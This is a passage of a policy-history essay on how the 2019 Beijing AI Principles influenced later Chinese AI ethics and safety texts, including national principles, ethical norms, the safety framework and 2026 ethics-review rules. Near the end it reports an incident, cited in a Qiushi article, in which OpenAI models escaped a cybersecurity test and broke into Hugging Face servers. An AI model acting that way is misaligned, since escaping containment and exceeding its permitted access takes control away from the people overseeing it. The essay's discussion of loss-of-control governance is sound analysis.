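# The influence of the Beijing AI Principles on later Chinese AI ethics and safety discourse

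## What the Beijing AI Principles said and how their influence can be judged

On 25 May 2019, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) released the Beijing AI Principles, fifteen voluntary principles for the research, use and governance of artificial intelligence. Unlike most such lists at the time, they call for continuous research on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks people can do, and of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people in nearly all of them. Chinese ministries, expert committees and laboratories have since issued many texts on AI ethics and safety, and some of the wording is similar. It is hard to establish whether the similarity comes from the Beijing text, because many of these documents involved the same few people and drew on the same earlier sources.

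### BAAI, the drafter and the endorsers

BAAI is a nonprofit research institute founded in 2018, according to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) and the Beijing city government back it, and its founding members include technology companies, the German think tank MERICS reports in *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*. Both government backers showed their support in October 2019, when a vice-minister of science and a vice-mayor of Beijing spoke at the opening of BAAI's conference, which Huanqiu covered in *2019北京智源大会在京开幕 中外学术大咖共话人工智能研究前沿* (2019). However, the technology news site TechNode noted that the State Council, China's cabinet, neither wrote nor endorsed the principles. TechNode also wrote that MOST "very likely" approved them, but this is an inference.

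Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who also headed BAAI's centre for AI ethics, led the drafting. The fullest record of the release is *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, an English text on the website of the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, which Zeng directs. In *Beijing's AI Principles*, the blogger greentfrapp (2019), who worked from the Chinese original, found no significant difference between it and the English text apart from some mistranslations.

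Sources give different release dates. TechNode and some later reprints give 28 May, but the state news agency's report, Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019), appeared on 26 May and placed the release on "Saturday", 25 May. The later date probably comes from web postings, since bibliographies date BAAI's own post of the text to 28 May, and China Daily's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for intl cooperation* (2019) has 28 May at its head and 25 May in its text.

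Sources also disagree about whether Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent signed. TechNode lists the three companies as individual endorsers, while Xinhua attributes the endorsement to "an AI industrial league involving firms like Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent". Zeng's centre lists Tsinghua University, Peking University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry body, the Artificial Intelligence Industry Technology Innovation Strategic Alliance, but no individual company. That list ends in "etc.", so the companies may have signed separately, but they probably endorsed the text only as members of the alliance. This would be a weaker commitment than signing individually, and it weakens any claim that the companies' later ethics codes derive from the Beijing text.

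### The fifteen principles

Seven principles concern research and development. Under "Do Good", "For Humanity" and "Be Responsible", AI should benefit people and the environment and respect privacy, dignity and rights, and developers should consider ethical, legal and social risks. "Control Risks" and "Be Ethical" cover properties of the systems, such as robustness, fairness and transparency. "Be Diverse and Inclusive" and "Open and Share" concern who benefits from AI and include a warning against data and platform monopolies.

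Three principles cover use. Users should know enough to operate a system as its designers intended ("Use Wisely and Properly"). People affected by the system should be able to give informed consent and withdraw their data ("Informed-consent"), and they should have training to help them adapt ("Education and Training"). The last five principles cover governance. They call for caution about applications that could displace many workers ("Optimizing Employment") and for rules that keep pace with the technology ("Adaptation and Moderation"). The other three are "Harmony and Cooperation", "Subdivision and Implementation" and "Long-term Planning".

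Most of this could have appeared in any list of AI principles from 2019. Danit Gal, who compared the Chinese texts of that year for the British foundation Nesta, found that the contents closely match existing international principles. Four clauses matter for what came later.

The "Control Risks" clause calls for continuous work on the "maturity, robustness, reliability, and controllability" of AI systems, to protect data, the systems themselves and their surroundings. Controllability is listed alongside reliability as an engineering property. The clause does not mention systems that resist correction, so it falls well short of the later idea of loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

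The principle "Harmony and Cooperation" recommends cooperation across disciplines, sectors and countries to avoid a "malicious AI race". The Beijing AI Principles do not define this race or name its participants. The word "malicious" also leaves room for ordinary competition, which the government was openly pursuing. Race avoidance had a foreign precedent in the Asilomar AI Principles, a list of 23 from an American-led conference in 2017. The Beijing clause ends with the philosophy of "Optimizing Symbiosis", a phrase with no obvious foreign model. According to Gal, Zeng explained it as the Chinese idea of harmony, in which forms of life evolve together without competing, and applied it to people and machines.

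"Subdivision and Implementation" is the hardest of the four clauses to use for tracing influence. It calls for more detailed guidelines for particular fields and for putting the principles into practice over the whole life cycle of AI. China later produced many such guidelines, but almost any later rule would fit such a general request, so the match is very weak evidence that the clause influenced them.

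"Long-term Planning", which is two sentences long, encourages continuous research on the potential risks of "Augmented Intelligence", AGI and superintelligence, and suggests "strategic designs" to keep AI beneficial to society and nature. It does not assign the research to anyone, prohibit any capability or set a point at which development should stop. The document's long-term outlook was rare among global principles. Gal called it unique, but the Asilomar list and the OpenAI Charter of 2018 had both already dealt with very advanced AI. TechNode contrasted the outlook with the blander principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had issued a few days earlier.

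### What was already in circulation

The Chinese government had decided to produce ethical norms for AI two years before BAAI published the Beijing AI Principles. The State Council's AI development plan of July 2017, available in English in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), calls for norms in some areas by 2020, an initial system of laws, norms and "AI security assessment and control capabilities" by 2025, and a more complete system by 2030. It also provides for a code of conduct for AI product development, a traceability and accountability system, and international work on "robot alienation and safety supervision". Officials would therefore have had instructions to write ethics texts even without the Principles.

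Zeng had already led the Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles in 2018, which MERICS traces to the concept of harmony in Chinese philosophy. That December, Zeng, Lu and Huangfu (2018), in *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, catalogued 27 sets of principles: 13 from academic and non-governmental bodies, 4 from governments and 10 from industry. The only Chinese set was Zeng's own. They sorted the lists by ten topics, using keywords and a language model that found words of similar meaning, and concluded that most lists left out AGI and superintelligence. They recommended long-term planning for both, more attention to safety, and a move from "human-centered" to "harmonious" principles. Each recommendation has a counterpart in the Beijing text, published five months later. The study also received funding from a research centre under MOST, so people around the ministry could have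 encountered these ideas without reading BAAI's document.

Zeng was also not the first in China to write about superintelligence. In 2015 Huang Tiejun, a Peking University professor who has since led BAAI as president and then chairman, published a mostly hopeful article on a machine "superbrain" and found no fundamental barrier to building one. In the same year a Chinese translation of an American blog essay on superintelligence spread widely on WeChat and irritated at least one specialist, Wang (2015), who asked in *奇点理论* ("Singularity Theory") whether such ideas were science or junk. In another essay, the philosopher Zhao Tingyang treated superintelligence as an existential risk and proposed, among other safeguards, a self-destruct device for any AI that tries to modify its own programming. Jeffrey Ding's *The Bostrom of China?* brought Zhao's essay to English readers in 2018. Zhou Zhihua,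 a machine-learning researcher at Nanjing University, went further in a 2018 essay and argued that researchers should not pursue strong AI even if it is possible.

Foreign principles were also circulating in Chinese. In November 2017, researchers at Tencent and a government think tank published a book with a chapter that discusses the Asilomar principles in detail, according to *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, Ding's 2018 report for the Future of Humanity Institute. Chinese researchers were helping to translate the ethics guidelines of the IEEE, an engineers' association. The same think tank cited Asilomar in a white paper on AI security, as DigiChina's *Translation* of the paper shows. But there was little direct contact. Ding counted one person who worked at a Chinese institution among the more than 150 at the Asilomar conference.

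### The double meaning of anquan

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so translators have to choose one or give both. The English version of the 2017 plan uses "safe, reliable, and controllable" in one place and "secure and controllable" in another. New America's *Translation* (2019) of a Chinese industry pledge has "secure/safe and controllable", and DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of the national Governance Principles has "safe/secure". Zeng and colleagues wrote in English, so they could put cyberattacks and confidentiality under security, and verification and human control under safety.

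The ambiguity of *anquan* matters politically. MERICS interprets "societal security" in official usage as the maintenance of stability on the Communist Party's terms. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes a Chinese standard on generative AI whose security requirements cover both output that incites the overthrow of the socialist system and models able to "deceive humans, self-replicate, or self-modify". A later official text that often uses *anquan* may therefore be about censorship, hacking or AI that escapes human control. Readers can tell which only from the context, so counting uses of the term would exaggerate the influence of the Beijing AI Principles.

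### Four kinds of evidence and their rivals

Explicit citation, recurring distinctive wording, people who worked on both texts, and institutions that carried an idea forward could all be evidence that the Beijing AI Principles influenced a later text. Later texts to compare include the national Governance Principles of June 2019, the Ethical Norms of 2021, and the 2024 Beijing statement on red lines (things that AI systems should never do). Any resemblance could also have other explanations. Both texts may draw on a common source, their authors may have worked in parallel, or the idea may have come from abroad after 2019.

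A citation is the clearest evidence of influence, but policy documents seldom have footnotes, so the absence of one proves little. Citations also need checking, because some web pages print the eight national Governance Principles under the Beijing document's name. The Chinese text of those eight principles is signed by the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee (2019) and dated 17 June. UNESCO's *Beijing Consensus on artificial intelligence and education* (2019) came from the same city in the same month as BAAI's text, but it is a separate document. It also matters who is citing. Zeng (2020), in *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society*, grouped the Beijing principles with the national committee's, but he had worked on both.

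Shared wording is evidence of influence only if it was rare before the Beijing AI Principles were published in May 2019. "Fairness" and "controllability" were already common. The national principles' phrase about a capacity for *anquan* assessment and control is also weak evidence, because the State Council had set the same goal in 2017 and the committee had no need to borrow it from BAAI. "Optimizing Symbiosis" was rare, but its later use may be traceable to Zeng rather than to the document. Symbiosis reappeared in *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI* (2023), which Zeng's own centre, the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, published on its website.

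When the same people work on two texts, those drafting the later one almost certainly know the earlier one. Zeng and Huang both sat on the seven-member committee behind the national principles, according to New America's *Translation* of that document. But their membership cannot show that the Beijing document itself changed the national principles. Zeng had urged planning for AGI in December 2018 and would presumably have urged it on the committee even if BAAI had released nothing. He was still arguing for safety in a February 2026 interview about superintelligence (China Daily, *Superintelligence development*, 2026).

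Publication dates can also mislead, because when several groups are writing at once, the first to publish may not have had the idea first. MOST set up the committee in March 2019, and in May the science minister said that it was already drafting. A separate industry alliance published its draft pledge on 31 May, six days after BAAI's release.

Institutions can provide evidence of influence over a longer period. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network that began in February 2025 as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, its founding members include BAAI, Peking University, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, all of which backed the principles in 2019. This overlap is weak evidence of influence, since a national network of this kind would probably have included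 them anyway. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes CnAISDA as a coalition of existing institutions that spares the government from having to "pick winners". A sustained research programme that one of these institutions started because of a clause in the principles would be much better evidence.

Foreign influence becomes the more likely explanation as the years pass. According to *New report on the state of AI safety in China*, by Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that tracks safety work, a few leading Chinese experts voiced worries about advanced AI from 2016, more did so after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, and the subject became more mainstream in 2023. Also in 2023, China signed the Bletchley Declaration, an intergovernmental statement on AI risks, and Chinese and Western scientists began to issue the joint statements that Wasil and Durgin collect. The author of a 2024 text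 on loss of control could draw on all of these more readily than on a two-sentence clause from 2019. The best place to look for the Beijing text's own effect is therefore in official passages on the risks of very advanced AI from between May 2019 and about 2022. The first candidate came only 23 days after BAAI's release, when it is hardest to rule out that the two texts were drafted in parallel.

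## The national Governance Principles of June 2019

The National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee issued its Governance Principles for "responsible AI" on 17 June 2019. Because the committee belonged to MOST, its principles had an official authority that BAAI's lacked. Two years later, MERICS still considered them the most official statement of China's approach to AI ethics. Several clauses closely resemble those in the Beijing AI Principles.

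### The committee and its eight principles

The office that carries out the State Council's 2017 AI plan created the committee to strengthen work on AI's legal, ethical and social problems, according to the committee's release note. Xue Lan, the committee's chair, dated its creation to March 2019, but *China issues 8 principles for AI governance* (Liu, 2019), a report for the state broadcaster CGTN, gave February. The office held its yearly work conference on 15 February, according to CSET's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*, so it may have decided to create the committee then and convened it in March. Either way, the committee existed roughly two months or more before BAAI published its principles.

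Xue was dean of Schwarzman College at Tsinghua University. New America lists the other six members as Li Renhan of Shanghai University, Gao Qiqi of the East China University of Political Science and Law, Huang Tiejun of Peking University, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Zhou Bowen of the online retailer JD.com, and Yin Qi of the facial-recognition company Megvii. The investor Kai-Fu Lee reportedly sent written recommendations to the first meeting. The committee therefore had several sources of ideas besides the two members with links to BAAI.

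The eight principles are harmony and friendliness, fairness and justice, inclusivity and sharing, respect for privacy, safety and controllability, shared responsibility, open collaboration, and agile governance. Each is a short paragraph addressed to everyone involved in developing AI, and none sets penalties. They mostly concern bias, personal data, unequal access and legal responsibility. "Agile governance" means finding and dealing with risks while the technology is still developing, and improving how AI is managed along the way. The last sentence of that principle is the only one in the eight principles about more advanced AI.

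### What Zeng and Huang did

Zeng, the lead drafter of the Beijing text, also sat on the national committee, but his exact part in its work is unclear. MERICS credits him with a leading role in drafting several of the main Chinese documents but does not specify which. BrainCog's *Advisory and Working Groups*, a list of Zeng's posts on the website of his brain-inspired AI project, lists him only as a member from 2019.

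Zeng was certainly one of the committee's public voices. *Principles set to regulate AI research, applications* (Zhang, 2019) quotes him on "the principles we issued today" and on the need to educate developers and the public about AI's effects. He told Liu that many companies were developing "human-centric approaches", whereas China would like to promote harmony between humans and ecology. He had recommended the same shift in his December 2018 survey. The national principle of harmony could therefore have come directly from Zeng rather than through BAAI's document.

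Huang's role in the Beijing text is harder to establish. Peng (2023), in the *China Securities Journal*, identifies him as secretary-general of AITISA, the industry alliance that endorsed the text. If he already held the post in 2019, he was probably involved in the endorsement. He would almost certainly have known the text, but there is no evidence that he wrote any of it or argued for its clauses on the national committee.

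### The two texts and an industry draft

A third Chinese document from the same weeks helps to distinguish borrowing from common vocabulary. On 31 May the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a different body from AITISA, published a draft Joint Pledge on self-discipline for comment. A think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology led the alliance's founding in 2017, and New America counted more than 250 regular members. MOST, by contrast, backed the other two texts. If a phrase appears in all three documents, it was probably in general circulation that spring, so its presence in both the Beijing and the national text is weak evidence that one came from the other.

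The quotations below come from the English text on the website of Zeng's centre and from the translations that New America published.

| Subject | Beijing AI Principles (25 May) | Draft Joint Pledge (31 May) | Governance Principles (17 June) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monopolies | Open platforms to avoid "data/platform monopolies" | Break "data islands and platform monopolies" | Avoid "data and platform monopolies" |
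| Withdrawing data | "Data and service revocation mechanisms" | No clause | "Personal data authorization and revocation mechanisms" |
| Life cycle | Apply the principles throughout research, development and application | Keep systems safe and controllable "throughout their lifecycle" | Apply the principles throughout the life of products and services |
| Future risks | Research on Augmented Intelligence, AGI and superintelligence | Research on the "potential risks of artificial intelligence development" | Research on "increasingly advanced AI" |
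| Human control | Improve controllability | Let people take over promptly, to avoid "loss of system control" | Improve controllability |
| Responsibility | Make systems more "accountable" | Identify the responsible party when harm occurs | Set up an accountability mechanism for developers, users and beneficiaries |
| Employment | Caution about applications with huge effects on jobs | Retrain workers whom AI has replaced | No clause |
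| AI race | Avoid a "malicious AI race" | No clause | No clause |

The industry draft has nearly the same warning about monopolies, so the national text need not have taken it from the Beijing Principles, although the warning is specific enough to look borrowed. All three texts also refer to the life cycle, to cooperation across disciplines and borders, and to the progress of human civilisation. The Beijing and national preambles share the phrase "community of common destiny", but this is a standard slogan of Chinese foreign policy.

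In one place the national text is closer to the industry draft than to BAAI's. Both pair robustness with resistance to tampering, which the Beijing clause on controlling risks does not mention. The industry draft also shares "maturity" and "robustness" with the Beijing clause. An alliance of this size is unlikely to have rewritten its pledge in the six days after BAAI's release, so the simpler explanation is that both texts drew on a common stock of phrases. The alliance was, however, linked to the other two groups through Tsinghua, which was one of its vice-chairs, had endorsed the Beijing text and employed the national committee's chair.

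The pledge also goes further on human control than either of the other texts, since it provides for people to take over a system before its loss of control does damage. Later Chinese writing on loss of control therefore had a precedent in a 2019 industry document that BAAI did not write.

Only two of the shared items in the table are missing from the pledge or much weaker there. The first is the withdrawal of data. The two Chinese clauses on this probably share a foreign source, the European Union's data protection regulation, which had applied since 2018 and allows people to withdraw consent. They also differ in scope, since BAAI's covers services as well as data and applies "when unexpected circumstances occur", while the committee's concerns permission to use personal data and has no such condition.

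The second is the closing sentence on future AI. In both texts it begins with continuing research into the potential risks of AI more capable than today's and ends with an assurance that AI will always be beneficial. The pledge has a general call for research on risks but no such assurance. This is the best textual evidence for a link between the Beijing AI Principles and the Governance Principles, and future AI is also the subject on which BAAI's text was most unusual.

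However, the two texts look more alike in English than they are. In New America's translation, AI should move in a direction "beneficial to society", which is close to BAAI's "beneficial to society and nature", but the phrase in the Chinese text is 有利于人类, "beneficial to humankind". Another English version, which the Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences (2019) reposted from China Daily, includes a sentence saying that governance should be "adaptive and inclusive". This resembles BAAI's principle of "Adaptation and Moderation", but the Chinese text contains no such sentence.

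### What the committee left out and added

The largest change is in the sentence on future AI. BAAI named AGI and superintelligence, while the committee wrote 更高级人工智能 ("more advanced AI"), which could mean superintelligence or simply the next generation of image recognition. The usual translation, "increasingly advanced AI", suggests gradual improvement a little more strongly than the Chinese does. But the committee made the request firmer. BAAI only encouraged research and suggested that strategic designs "should be considered", while the committee called directly for continued research and added that the risks should be anticipated.

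Public remarks at the launch hint at why the two terms disappeared. According to Zhang, Xue cited data privacy, machine ethics, safety and the misuse of AI for deepfakes as examples of problems. Li Renhan said that AI is "not as uncontrollable or mystical as some people think". A committee with this outlook may well have found superintelligence too speculative for a national document, though neither Xue nor Li was asked about the wording.

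The national principles also omit the warning against a "malicious AI race". The State Council's plan aims to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, so a committee created to help carry out that plan had an obvious reason to avoid the subject. The reason for omitting the employment clause is less clear, since the industry draft had a provision on retraining. The closest equivalent in the national text is a line about helping disadvantaged groups to adapt.

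The national principles also drop "Optimizing Symbiosis", but the idea may have survived. Danit Gal's essay for Nesta treats the national phrase "human-machine harmony" as a more direct translation of the same concept. If so, the committee's wording is closer to Zeng's Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles of 2018 than to BAAI's text. The phrase could still serve a different purpose in the national text than in earlier documents. MERICS notes that the 2017 plan also calls for "public opinion guidance", and suggests that talk of harmony may be meant to prepare society for more data-driven monitoring. That is speculative, and the national text itself links harmony to human values and common well-being.

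Some of the committee's additions had precedents in the Beijing AI Principles, in which BAAI had asked for accountable systems and for rules that keep pace with the technology. The committee turned the first into a mechanism that assigns duties to people and named the second "agile governance". *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China* (Wu, Huang and Gong, 2020) also lists accountability among five themes common to AI principles around the world. The committee's reservation about sovereignty was not in the Beijing text. It wanted an international framework "with full respect for each country's principles and practices", whereas BAAI had simply called for global cooperation.

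### Borrowing or parallel drafting

The order of release, the presence of Zeng and Huang on the committee, and the shared wording support the view that the Beijing AI Principles influenced the national text. The main objection is the timetable. The committee's release note describes the drafting as the committee's main task for the year and lists an online call for suggestions, repeated discussion among experts and consultation with many parties, which would have been hard to fit between 25 May and 17 June. The science minister's remark in May is consistent with an earlier start, as is New America's report that people who followed Chinese policy had expected the document for several weeks. Most of the national text therefore probably existed in draft before BAAI published the Beijing AI Principles.

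This does not rule out borrowing. Committees add sentences late, and Zeng could have shown his colleagues a draft of the Beijing text well before its release. But the national committee could just as easily have influenced the Beijing text. Zeng joined the committee two or three months before BAAI's announcement, and its early discussions may have shaped what he wrote for BAAI. An early committee draft would help decide between these possibilities. If it already had the closing sentence on future AI, the publication of BAAI's text cannot have been the cause.

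Parallel drafting explains the similarities with fewer assumptions than copying does. The two groups shared a ministry and at least one author, and many other principles were available when they wrote. TechNode's *Beijing AI principles a step in the right direction* (2019) includes 2018 statements by Google, IBM, Baidu and Tencent in its timeline. Under these conditions, the texts would probably be similar even if neither group had copied from the other.

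Zeng had already called for long-term planning in 2018, so the case that he personally influenced the closing sentence is stronger than the case that the Beijing AI Principles did. They may have helped him by giving him agreed wording that leading universities had endorsed, but there is no direct evidence that he used them this way.

Writers who discussed the texts soon afterwards did not claim that one came from the other. Gal found "considerable similarity" between the Governance Principles and both the Beijing AI Principles and the industry pledge. MERICS said only that the Beijing AI Principles "preceded" the national ones. Wu and colleagues described the ministry's text first, then added that BAAI "also published" a set. Huang, one of that article's three authors, had sat on the committee and could have known of any borrowing. But a survey article has little reason to cover drafting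 history, so his silence is only slight evidence against borrowing.

Within a few months the national text had become the usual official reference. Huanqiu reported that the vice-minister of science, Li Meng, cited it at BAAI's conference in October 2019 as showing China's basic attitude to responsible AI. *China's AI Principles Have Met With Initial Success, National Committee's Head Says* (Dou, 2020) reports Xue's statement in June 2020 that more companies had issued internal policies based on it. The committee's Ethical Norms of 2021 name the Governance Principles and the 2017 plan as the documents they implement. Phrases that the Beijing and national texts share could therefore have reached later official documents through the Governance Principles alone, but references to AGI and superintelligence could not, because the committee had left both terms out.

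## Later official texts on AI ethics and safety, 2021 to 2026

BAAI's concern with the controllability of AI appears in all the main official texts from 2021 to 2026 as human control, usually in more specific terms than in 2019. Its concern with the long-term risk of AGI dropped out of the ethics documents, and when officials took up a similar worry again, they wrote about loss of control instead.

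### Human control

The Expert Committee published the Ethical Norms on 25 September 2021. They contain six basic requirements and eighteen more for people who manage, develop, supply or use AI. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS told the South China Morning Post that the norms were the government's "first specification" on AI ethics, after "high-level principles".

The Norms are more specific about control than the Beijing AI Principles, in which BAAI listed controllability among the engineering properties of a good system. The committee gave people the right to decline an AI service, and to break off an interaction with AI or stop a system at any time. The clause ends "Ensure that AI is always under human control", in the translation that accompanies CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021).

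Another English version of the clause uses the phrase "meaningful human control". This version appears in the AI policy database AGORA as *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021). It comes from the website of Zeng's centre, which posted it two days after the Norms came out. The Chinese clause has no word for "meaningful". The phrase is common in international debates about autonomous weapons, so the translators may have had those debates in mind. Zeng's circle was evidently following the Norms closely, but a quick translation is not evidence that Zeng wrote the clause or that the committee took it from the 2019 text.

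The committee had another precedent, the takeover clause in the draft industry pledge of May 2019. The right to break off an interaction also somewhat resembles BAAI's narrower clause on revoking data and services.

The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025 adds technical means of control. The standards committee TC260 and the national computer emergency response centre, both under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, released it. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, point to an appendix on trustworthy AI that begins with loss of control. The framework's drafters want a control system at critical stages so that "humans retain the final decision-making authority", and they suggest "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. The framework is not binding. Its drafters say they wrote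 the first version to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping had proposed, rather than the Beijing AI Principles.

The AI ethics review measures of 2026 made human control part of ethics review. Under Article 15, reviewers check whether users can "control, guide, and intervene in the basic operation of models and systems", according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*. They also check whether a system is robust in extreme situations and whether its developers have plans for monitoring and emergencies. A developer could probably meet much of Article 15 with a reliable off switch and good documentation. These checks are closer to the engineering sense of controllability in the Beijing AI Principles than to the risk of losing control described in the framework.

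In May 2026 TC260 published ethics guidelines for AI applications with nine principles. The summary in SESEC's *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005 Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026) lists one as "Control Remains with Humans", and China Daily quotes a similar line, that "the leadership over AI applications belongs to humans". Seven of the principles match the list in Article 3 of the review measures. The other two, on agile governance and inclusive sharing, closely follow headings in the national Governance Principles. The principle on inclusive sharing also comes with a rejection of monopolies, a subject from the 2019 texts that the national committee had raised again in Article 14 of the Ethical Norms. Some vocabulary from 2019 lasted seven years, but the headings suggest that it came from the national committee rather than BAAI.

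Xi (2026), in *Full text*, told the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July that countries should "ensure that AI is always under human control", the same words CSET used to translate the 2021 clause. Anyone who used the phrase after that could have been quoting Xi, so later uses are almost no help in tracing the influence of the 2019 Principles.

Official support for human control does not always lead to binding requirements. In a December 2025 draft of rules on AI companions, regulators proposed that a person take over in high-risk situations, such as when a user was thinking of suicide. The final version of April 2026 instead asks providers to take "necessary intervention measures" and to contact a guardian or emergency contact. AI Safety in China describes this change in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

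### From AGI to loss of control

The committee's 2021 Ethical Norms, with 25 articles, are longer than its 2019 Governance Principles but contain less about advanced AI. They omit the earlier document's vague reference to "increasingly advanced AI". In Article 8, the committee asks managers to study "potential risks" in AI development, monitor them and set up early warnings. It also tells readers not to "underestimate or exaggerate ethical risks", which recalls Li Renhan's remark at the 2019 launch.

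This is fairly strong evidence against a lasting effect of BAAI's "Long-term Planning" clause. If the clause had changed the committee's views, the Norms would have been the natural place for it to appear. The Norms cover strategic planning and resource allocation as well as the everyday conduct of companies and users, so a clause on superintelligence would not have been out of place, even if companies and users would have had little use for it.

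The review measures of 2026 do not mention AGI or superintelligence either. Their closest category is "highly autonomous" decision systems for situations with risks to safety or health, which could cover a future superintelligence but also covers driverless cars.

The worry that AI could escape human control reappeared in the internet regulator's safety documents. TC260 raised it in the first version of its framework, in 2024, and version 2.0 goes further. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considers the treatment of extreme risks one of the most important changes in the new version. According to Sheehan and Singer, Hong wrote that it brought existential risks, including AI that evolves uncontrollable behaviour, into policy considerations.

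The framework also warns of "loss of control" over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. In that passage the danger is that terrorists gain this knowledge from AI, and the system may still be under human control. Neither passage closely resembles BAAI's clause. BAAI asked for research on types of AI that did not yet exist, while the framework pairs each risk with a countermeasure for systems that companies are building or using. Officials can also warn of loss of control without taking a position on whether AGI is coming, which may be one reason the term has been more widely adopted.

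Sheehan and Singer link the revision to advances in the year before it, especially the spread of open-source models and the arrival of reasoning models. These advances explain its timing much better than the 2019 Beijing AI Principles do. The same is true of TC260's 90-page report on AI agents, published in spring 2026. The report maps eleven threats, mostly practical ones such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools. According to the AI Safety in China newsletter, its proposals for limiting autonomy and enabling intervention also reflect some concern about loss of control.

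The strongest language appeared in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, on 16 November 2026. In an essay on the practical challenges of global AI governance, Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models "already show signs of escaping human constraints" (已有脱离人类约束的迹象). The essay added that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion", and that risks to human survival might even follow. On 27 November the journal's website ran an excerpt containing this passage, titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* According to *Trump on superintelligence*, a November 2026 LessWrong post, Matt Sheehan called the passage the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

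In substance, this passage is closer to BAAI's concern about superintelligence than anything in the Norms or the review measures. But Qing does not use the words AGI or superintelligence, or cite the Beijing AI Principles. The passage is a small part of a long essay, which is mostly about the gap between rich and poor countries, the fragmentation of international rules and geopolitical rivalry. Qing's remedies largely repeat Xi's July speech, including its list of laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Qing recommends that countries begin with less sensitive subjects, such as disaster relief and public health, which would leave the most alarming risk for later.

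An earlier article on the journal's website gives a better idea of where such arguments come from. In July 2026 Zhong Yan (2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), discussed an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Zhong explained it with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns the world into paperclips, then cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI escapes control completely. The article also mentions AGI, in a warning from Elon Musk. Its only sceptic, Yann LeCun, is also foreign. Zhong did not use the Chinese precedents available, such as BAAI's clause or Zhao Tingyang's essay on superintelligence.

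### How principles became a procedure

BAAI's request for more detailed guidelines, "Subdivision and Implementation", had one direct result. In September 2020 BAAI and its partners released *Artificial Intelligence for Children: Beijing Principles*, in which Zeng's circle applied the general approach to children. The institution, the people and the title carried over from 2019, so the influence is hard to doubt, but it is only an influence on BAAI's own later work. The government's 2026 rules on AI companions also protect children, banning virtual partners for minors and requiring parental consent for users under 14. However, protecting minors is an old aim of Chinese internet regulation, and nothing links the ban to the children's principles.

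The compulsory ethics review procedure grew out of rules for science and technology in general. The government issued Opinions on the ethics of science and technology in 2022 and trial Measures for ethics review in 2023. Geopolitechs describes the Opinions as the overall design and the 2023 Measures as the core mechanism, under which institutions review their own work and experts review high-risk cases a second time. AI was one important field among several, along with the life sciences. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026) is an English translation of an August 2025 draft of the AI measures, which cites the Opinions, the 2023 Measures and the law on scientific progress as its basis. The final version cites the same three and does not mention the Beijing AI Principles, the Governance Principles or the Ethical Norms. Article 13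 of the Norms had called for developers to strengthen ethics review, but officials could have taken the idea from other scientific fields.

Sources disagree about when the government issued the AI measures. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments adopted them on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China*, and the document bears the same date. The ministry announced them on 3 April, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026), and Geopolitechs gives the same day. AI Safety in China gives 2 April, possibly because the text went online then. The best publication date is therefore 3 April, but the measures took effect "upon the date of issuance", which may legally mean 20 March.

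The measures apply to AI research and development that may raise ethical risks for human dignity, public order, health, the environment or sustainable development. Universities, research institutes, medical institutions and companies must set up ethics committees that include experts in AI, its applications, ethics and law. The draft had required this only "where conditions permit", but officials removed that qualification. An institution without a suitable committee can pay an outside service centre to do the review.

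A project leader submits the research plan, the data sources, an explanation of how the algorithm works, a risk assessment and an emergency plan. At least five committee members must attend the review meeting. The committee has 30 days from accepting the application, or longer in complex cases, to approve the project, reject it or send it back for changes and another review. (The Chinese for the last option, 修改后再审, means "review again after modification", not "approval after modification" as in Geopolitechs' English translation.) The applicant has three working days to appeal. Committees check approved projects, generally at least once a year, and can suspend or stop them if the risks change.

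Some projects need a second opinion from experts whom a local authority or ministry brings together. They have another 30 days, and follow-up checks come at least every six months. The list covers three kinds of development:

- systems that combine people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health;
- models and applications that can influence public opinion or mobilise society;
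- highly autonomous decision systems for situations with risks to safety or health.

The second item reflects the state's long-standing concern with public opinion, which the Beijing AI Principles do not address. None of the three items depends on a model's general capability, so training a much more powerful system would not by itself trigger expert review.

### Other origins and the people involved

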